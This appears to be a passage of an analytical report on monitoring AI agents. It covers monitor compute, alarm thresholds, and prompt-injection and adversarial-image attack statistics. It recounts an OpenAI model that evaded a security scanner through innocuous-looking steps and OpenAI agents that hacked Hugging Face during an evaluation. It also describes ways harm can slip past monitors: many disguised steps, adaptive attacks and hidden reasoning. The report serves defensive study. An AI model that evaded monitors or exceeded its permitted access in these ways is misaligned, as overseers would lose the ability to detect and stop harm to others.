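| Anthropic's jailbreak safeguards | All exchanges on protected models | Can block a reply | Catch rate on real traffic |
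| OpenAI's Safety Reasoner | Selected content in some domains; steps in image and video generation | In real time or afterwards | Share flagged, catch rate, false-alarm rate |
| OpenAI's agent monitoring | Reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools, for models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol or more so; all tool use by Astra | Alert targeted within 30 minutes | Alarms, catch rate, false-alarm rate |

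None of these posts reports how many alarms on live traffic turned out to be real. The compute percentages aren't comparable because each company divides by a different total, and they don't show how long the reasoning was on a single item.

### Reading whole sessions

Some harms are visible only across many actions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that worked around a security scanner through steps that could each look acceptable. OpenAI paused the model's use and built a monitor that reads the whole session and can interrupt it. When the company replayed earlier incidents, the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and staff judged the remaining misses low in severity. The post gives no catch rate or false-alarm rate.

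Reading a whole session repeatedly is expensive. Let a session have *n* steps of *s* tokens each. A monitor that rereads everything after each step reads this many tokens in total:

s × n(n + 1) / 2

If a monitor rereads the whole transcript after every step, it would read about 10 million tokens to cover a 100,000-token session of 200 steps. Rereading only after every twentieth step would reduce that to 550,000, but a harm could then go undetected for up to 19 more steps. Reusing computation from the previous reading, as auto mode does, would greatly reduce the computation needed. Summaries would also reduce it, but they might omit the detail that matters.

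### When the alarm has to come first

A check that must finish before an action starts delays the agent by the check's full duration. OpenRouter's *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b*, a listing of companies that host the smaller safeguard model, shows speeds of 212 to 603 tokens a second. Including the time to start, 500 tokens of reasoning would take 1 to 3 seconds and 10,000 would take 17 to 48. Over 200 actions, 500-token checks would add 3 to 9 minutes, while 10,000-token checks would add between one hour and more than two and a half hours.

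At the listed prices, generating 10,000 tokens per item costs $0.002 to $0.003, or $2,000 to $3,000 for a million items. With a model this small, delay may make long reasoning on every action impractical before cost does.

Repeated readings can also cause less delay than longer reasoning. Eight 500-token readings can run in parallel and finish in about the time of one, while a single 4,000-token chain takes about eight times as long. When time is limited, an operator may prefer parallel readings even if the long chain would be somewhat more accurate.

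The alternative is to let the action go ahead and check it afterwards, as OpenAI sometimes does with Safety Reasoner. Let *d* be the catch rate and *w* the share of caught harms that the operator learns about in time to stop. Then:

share of harms prevented = d × w

A quick check that catches 70% of harms before they happen prevents more harm than a slow one that catches 90% but half of them too late, because the slow one prevents only 45%. Late detection is still useful if someone can undo the damage, such as by restoring a deleted file from a backup. Nobody can take back leaked data, so an action that might leak data needs to be checked before it runs.

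OpenAI's 30-minute target for agents starts when the monitoring system flags the activity, which may be some time after the activity began. For the most serious alarms, staff then have another 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false before they are expected to pause the work. Even if everyone meets these targets, up to an hour could pass between the flag and the pause.

### From a good score to a usable alarm

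Researchers often summarise a monitor's scores with the *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect monitor has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. But an operator has to pick one threshold, usually one that few harmless items exceed, and a monitor with a high AUROC can still miss many harmful items at that threshold. For example, if every harmful item scored above 92% of harmless items and below the other 8%, the AUROC would be 0.92, but a threshold that only 5% of harmless items exceed would catch no harmful items.

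In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) tested probes that predicted whether an agent based on a small Qwen model would follow instructions injected into the tool results it read. One probe had an AUROC of 0.92 on single attempts. But with a threshold set on separate data to keep false alarms within 5%, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the instructions at least once in ten attempts. Gao had set a minimum of 40 such cases in advance and so calls the evidence insufficient. Still, a probe that caught 10% of independent cases would miss all 38 only about 2% of the time.

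These were probes, which don't reason in text, and they did better in other tests. On high-stakes requests, a monitor that combined a probe with text features had an AUROC of 0.96 and caught 64% at the 5% setting. The difficulties with thresholds apply to any monitor that gives a score.

False alarms accumulate over a session, as they do over repeated readings under the any-flag rule. Ten independent checks, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, have a 40% chance of raising at least one false alarm. Similarly, in the cascade example, a quick check that flags 1% of actions would flag something in 87% of sessions with 200 actions. If each flag sent the whole session for a long check, the operator would end up running the long check on most of the traffic.

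Setting a strict threshold also takes a lot of harmless data. Suppose the operator uses the highest score among *m* independent harmless cases as the threshold. The true false-alarm rate exceeds a target α only if none of those cases falls in the top α of harmless scores, which happens with probability (1 − α)^m. To keep that probability at or below 5%, the operator needs:

m ≥ log(0.05) / log(1 − α)

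A 5% target requires 59 cases, a 0.1% target requires 2,995, and a 0.01% target requires nearly 30,000. One of Gao's tests had 23 cases, too few even for a 10% target, so the procedure did not produce a usable threshold. The formula does not predict how many harms the monitor will catch.

Real traffic also has to resemble the data used to set the threshold, or the false alarm rate can exceed its target. In the injection tests, two monitors with thresholds meant to give at most 10% false alarms produced 18.7% and 20.0%.

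### Alarms that nobody acts on

Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, a commentary for the think tank cep, that detecting misconduct in one agent's record is different from raising useful alerts across millions of records. In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Coverage, speed and response all failed in that incident.

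The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring produced an alert on 19 July, six days after the peak ended, and the company then discovered its own role in the attack.

OpenAI claims in its technical report that its production guardrails would have identified the incident as unsafe. If so, the existing monitors were good enough, and the company had not applied them to this work. OpenAI was responsible for the incident and made this judgement afterwards, but the claim fits its admission in August that its monitoring had not covered all training and inference with tools.

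OpenAI also had earlier warnings. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an internal team saw models reaching the open internet in late May, and that a monitoring alert on 27 June did not stop the evaluation. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some signs and failed to act on others.

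OpenAI has since said it is putting significantly more compute into chain-of-thought monitoring so that it can intervene sooner. The extra compute could help catch signs that its monitors missed, but it would not have changed the outcome in June, when a monitor raised an alert and the evaluation continued.

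## Does the trend favour defenders?

Attackers can also increase their effort by making more attempts, searching longer for an input that works, or using a stronger model to write it. If an attacker multiplies effort by ten, the defender must multiply compute by some factor to hold the attack success rate constant. A factor below ten favours the defender and a factor above ten favours the attacker, provided that a unit of effort costs both sides about the same.

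### How much must the defender add?

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, measured something close to this. They gave classifiers of up to 11.6 billion parameters varying amounts of adversarial training on tasks such as recognising spam. They then worked out how much compute an attacker needed to fool a classifier on 2% of examples. The results roughly follow a power law:

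attacker's compute ∝ (defender's compute)^s

If the attacker multiplies its compute by 10, the defender has to multiply its own by 10^(1/s). That is about 3 if s is 2, 10 if s is 1, and 100 if s is 0.5. For every model size in the study, s was below 1, so the defender needed more than a tenfold increase. The defender did even worse against attacks that differed from those used in training.

Larger classifiers took more compute to attack, relative to the compute spent defending them. If that trend continued, attacking a big enough model would take more compute than defending it, but this is an extrapolation from fairly small models.

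*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026), a single-author preprint, reanalysed data from the same research. It found that the training compute needed to bring attack success below 10% grows as model size to the power 0.60. A model ten times as large would need about four times as much compute (2.6 to 6.0 times, using the 95% interval). That is encouraging for developers of large models, but it doesn't show how much more compute defenders need as attackers increase their effort.

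Both results concern training, which a developer does once. A monitor that reasons for longer uses more compute on every item it reads, including harmless ones. Suppose it reads a million items a day and an attacker makes 900 extra attempts at 5,000 tokens each, using 4.5 million more tokens. If the defender responds by doubling every check from 500 tokens to 1,000, it uses 500 million more, over a hundred times the attacker's increase. A cascade narrows this gap.

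The amount of computation an attacker needs also varies by method. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) counted the arithmetic operations an attacker needs to succeed on half of a set of harmful requests. The table shows these counts, in trillions, for two sizes of Qwen2.5.

| Type of attack | 0.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
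| Search using the model's internals | 20.0 | 399.7 | 20 times |
| Repeated rewriting by another model | 15.5 | 38.9 | 2.5 times |
| Ready-made templates | 8.2 | 22.8 | 2.8 times |

The larger model has 14 times as many parameters, so each step of the search takes about 14 times as much computation. This accounts for most of the twentyfold increase in computation, and the model being harder to fool accounts for much less. The other two methods need no access to the model's internals, and the computation they require rose less than threefold.

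None of these studies measures the ratio for a monitor's inference-time compute. Zaremba and colleagues varied both the attacker's effort and the defender's inference-time compute, but they measured the two in ways that are hard to compare.

### What repeated attempts do

Suppose a monitor misses each attempt with probability *m*, and the attacker makes *n* independent attempts. Then:

chance that at least one gets through = 1 − (1 − m)^n

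If the monitor misses 5% of attempts, an attacker who makes 25 attempts has a 72% chance of succeeding at least once. If it misses 1%, the chance is 22%. When the miss rate is small, the attacker's chance depends mostly on the miss rate multiplied by the number of attempts, so making ten times as many attempts cancels out a tenfold cut in the miss rate. Against 250 attempts, the monitor would need a miss rate of about 0.5% to hold the attacker's chance at 72%.

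The compute needed to cut the miss rate tenfold depends on how quickly the rate falls as compute increases. If every doubling of compute halves the miss rate, ten times the compute is enough. If every doubling removes only a quarter of the misses, the defender needs about 260 times as much. Once the miss rate has flattened, adding compute no longer reduces it.

Results for prompt injection against agents show that real attempts are less independent than the formula assumes. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes Anthropic's figures for Opus 5 and Opus 4.8. The Decoder gives figures for Opus 4.5 and VentureBeat for Opus 4.6. Yin and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Terra.

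| Model | Success in one attempt | Number of attempts | Success in at least one | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, low effort | 19.4% | 10 | 48.4% | 88% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | over 99.9% |

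The single-attempt figures for the two newest Claude models are too heavily rounded to show much. In the other rows, repeated attempts helped the attacker less than the formula predicts, probably because attacks fail almost every time in some scenarios. Repeated readings by a monitor also help less than the formula predicts, for the same reason.

An adaptive attacker can succeed more often than the formula predicts by learning from each failed attempt. Suppose the miss rate is 1% on the first attempt and learning raises it by half a percentage point after each failure. The chance of at least one success in 25 attempts is then 84%, compared with 22% without learning. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that two defences with attack success rates as low as 1% on static tests had rates above 95% under adaptive attack. Those defences changed the prompt and did not add reasoning, but the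 result is a good reason to distrust any robustness figure from a fixed set of attacks.

The formula also assumes that failed attempts have no consequences for the attacker. If an operator closes an account the first time the monitor catches an attack, an attacker facing a 5% miss rate has a 5% chance of success per account and needs a new account after each failure. Closing accounts may be a cheaper way to protect a system than extra reasoning, although false alarms would then lock out innocent users.

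More reasoning effort gave GPT-5.6 Terra little protection against repeated attacks. Going from low to high effort reduced the attacker's success rate from 19.4% to 17.6% on a single attempt, and from 48.4% to 43.6% within ten attempts. One extra attempt would cancel the single-attempt gain. On the Slack tasks in a second benchmark, high effort lowered single-attempt success from 63.1% to 51.4%, but success within ten attempts only from 95.2% to 91.4%. Yin and colleagues did not retrain their attacker for each effort setting, so a real attacker might do better against high effort than these figures suggest.

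### Reasoning that attackers can read

The benefit of longer reasoning can also depend on whether the attacker sees it. Wu and colleagues measured their gains against injected instructions and attempts to extract a secret by scoring only the final answers, as if the reasoning were hidden. When they looked for harmful or secret text in the reasoning, robustness fell on all three tasks as the reasoning budget grew from 100 to 16,000 tokens. The models had 7 to 32 billion parameters and came from the DeepSeek R1, Qwen, Phi and STAR-1 families.

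| Task | Robustness of the reasoning as it grew |
|---|---|
| Ignoring injected instructions | R1-Qwen-14B fell from about 90% to below 20% |
| Protecting a secret | R1-Qwen-14B fell by roughly 60% |
| Refusing harmful requests | Models fell by 20–40% |

The main cause is that a longer text has more places for something to go wrong. If each token has at least a probability *p* of revealing something it shouldn't, given everything before it, the chance of a leak somewhere in *L* tokens is at least:

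1 − (1 − p)^L

If the chance p of a leak at each token is 1 in 10,000, a chain of 100 tokens leaks about 1% of the time and a chain of 16,000 tokens about 80%. The real risk will vary from token to token, but extending a visible chain cannot undo an earlier leak.

How much this matters depends on what the attacker wants. A secret key is exposed as soon as it appears in visible reasoning, even if the final answer withholds it. Harmful instructions can be just as useful to an attacker in the reasoning as in the answer. With prompt injection, the attacker usually wants to change what the model does, so Wu and colleagues consider the large fall in that row less worrying in practice.

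Hiding the reasoning doesn't remove the risk entirely. If a model can call tools while it reasons, an injected instruction may cause harm before the model gives a final answer. In a simulation of this, Phi-4-reasoning's robustness fell from 100% to about 87% as its reasoning budget grew from 100 to 8,000 tokens. The models had no real tools, so the result is preliminary. Wu and colleagues also point to a public competition in which participants extracted hidden reasoning from o1-preview and o1-mini at least ten times each, in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

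A monitor's reasoning should be easier to keep private than an assistant's, because a monitor only has to return a verdict. But an adaptive attacker can still learn from the verdict whether an attempt worked, and would learn much more if every refusal came with an explanation.

### Attacks that change what the model perceives

Private reasoning doesn't help if the attack has already corrupted what the model reasons about. McDonald and colleagues studied this with images. An attacker with access to a model's gradients can calculate which small changes to an image will move the model towards a chosen answer. The altered image may look normal to a person even though the model interprets it as something quite different.

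In one test, several models described an altered photograph of an American coot, a black waterbird, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to name the subject from each description alone. A model with no adversarial training described a person swimming, and Claude answered "seashore" both with and without extended thinking. A model with extensive adversarial training described a black bird, and Claude answered correctly only with extended thinking.

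McDonald and colleagues propose that inference-time compute helps more when the parts of an attacked input resemble what the model saw in training. To test this, they told the model to trust a written description over the image and measured how many optimisation steps an attacker needed to change its answer. They increased compute by repeating the description. These are the results for large alterations.

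| Adversarial training | No instruction | Description once | Description five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 steps | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Light | 6.7 | 8.0 | 9.2 |
| Extensive | 25.4 | 50.8 | 63.2 |

For the extensively trained model, the instruction doubled the number of steps the attacker needed. But the instruction also gave the model new information, so only repeating it tests the effect of extra compute alone. Repetition raised the number of steps from 50.8 to 63.2, with a standard error of 8 to 10 steps on each figure. With smaller alterations, the lightly trained model benefited too, from 18.8 steps without the instruction to 27.2 with five repetitions.

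The team also had models identify 200 images that other researchers had altered by attacking different models. Writing a chain of thought raised accuracy by 6.5 percentage points with no adversarial training, 9.5 with light training and 11 with extensive training. Only the last two gains met the team's strict threshold for statistical significance, but the differences between the three gains could be due to chance.

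The experiment mentioned earlier, in which reasoning helped an open model much more after adversarial training, is more convincing because it compared versions of one model, InternVL 3.5, over 30 runs. In some versions, the training itself seems to have produced most of the possible improvement, and further reasoning then added little.

Adversarial training lowered scores on unaltered images when the models did not use a chain of thought. The two adversarially trained models scored 61.5% and 62.0%, compared with 69.5% for the model without this training. McDonald and colleagues therefore suggest adversarial training mainly for security uses, and in the version presented at ICLR 2026 they recommend combining it with inference-time defences.

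The finding applies most directly to monitors that read screenshots. An attacker will rarely have access to a private monitor's gradients, but the 200 images show that attacks built on one model can work on another.

### The case for defenders

Defenders can put compute where the stakes are high. An operator can check a command that deletes data far more thoroughly than a routine one.

There is some evidence that more reasoning can reveal concealed harm. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested harmful requests split into fragments that the model had to combine. In the shortest contexts, the share of unsafe responses fell from 28% at low reasoning effort to 9% at medium and 8% at high. At medium effort, an attacker would therefore need roughly three times as many independent attempts as at low effort to get the same number of unsafe responses on average.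 At low effort, the model had usually combined the fragments but had not recognised the result as harmful. A monitor looking for a plan spread over many actions faces a similar problem, although the models in this study were responding to requests rather than monitoring.

Defenders can also point to the recent trend in prompt injection. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. The 3.7% success rate given earlier was measured without additional safeguards, which were presumably in place for these tests. In mid-2025, *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* found that progress in robustness still lagged well behind progress in capability.

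If the 129 scenarios were a random sample of attacks, the true success rate could still be as high as 2.3%, at 95% confidence. But real attackers don't choose attacks at random. Willison (2026), a programmer, makes this point about a public test in which 6,000 attempts failed. He accepts that training has made such attacks much harder, but advises against deploying a system in which one successful attack could cause irreversible damage.

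The improvement also varies between developers. On the benchmark that Schneier quotes, attackers succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol within 15 attempts in 20.0% of cases, only slightly less than the 20.8% for GPT-5.5.

Much of the progress comes from better training and added safeguards, so it isn't evidence that longer reasoning favours defenders. Anthropic reports that improved safeguards cut an adaptive attacker's success rate against Opus 4.5 in a browser from 8.0% to 1.4%. Defenders still benefit, whatever the cause. They only have to make attacks cost more than they are worth, which Ehghaghi and colleagues consider a more realistic goal than perfect robustness.

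### The case for attackers

Attackers can use AI models as well. Yin and colleagues trained their attacking model against three OpenAI models in turn, and it then succeeded on a benchmark it had never trained on. Howe and colleagues found that attack success rose smoothly with the attacker's compute, even against adversarially trained classifiers. They increased the number of search steps rather than the length of the attacker's reasoning, so their result is only indirect evidence that attackers gain from reasoning.

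There is better evidence that attackers benefit from choosing where to strike. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. In the graphical interface, a series of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them. An attacker who can reach both would target the graphical interface. In the study by Ehghaghi and colleagues, the compute needed to break a single model varied by up to five times between categories of harm. An operator who adds reasoning evenly across categories may leave the weakest one almost as easy to attack as before.

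Attackers can also keep arguing with a model. *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) tested nine frontier reasoning models under pressure over several turns. Most resisted significantly better than ordinary models, but misleading suggestions worked on all nine. Long reasoning made the models overconfident, so a defence that relied on their confidence failed. A monitor that reads a finished record isn't exposed to this pressure unless the agent can reply to its objections.

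The argument that attackers need only one success is strongest when a single action does all the damage, such as leaking a password. It is weaker when the harm takes many steps and the operator can interrupt it, because the defender then needs to catch only one step. If a monitor catches 30% of harmful steps and an agent must complete ten of them unnoticed, the agent would succeed about 3% of the time (0.7^10), assuming the misses are independent. Correlated errors would raise that figure, perhaps by a lot if the agent disguised every step in the same way.

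### Are supervised models becoming harder to read?

All of these comparisons assume that there is evidence for the monitor to find. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, although the company considers Astra better aligned overall.

If such a decline continued, it could outweigh improvements in monitors. Suppose a monitor catches only harmful episodes that leave readable evidence. Its overall catch rate is then *v* × *c*, where *v* is the share of harmful episodes that leave such evidence and *c* is the share of those that the monitor catches. In an invented example, *v* falls from 90% to 60% while a better monitor raises *c* from 70% to 90%. The overall catch rate falls from 63% to 54%, even though the monitor catches a larger share of the readable cases.

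Evidence on the wider trend is mixed. Canale's review of earlier work cites studies in which the largest models were best at retaining hidden behaviour through safety training. It also cites a preprint in which undetected deception fell with model size, from 34% in the smallest Llama 3 model to 14% in the largest, but only when the lie detector was accurate enough.

Changes in how models are built could reduce v further. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were alarmed by Astra's use of *looped transformers*, a design that passes information through the same layers repeatedly before producing each token. Such a model can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. The experts worried less about Astra than about other companies extending the technique until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting organisation AI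 Futures Project, urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping chains of thought monitorable.
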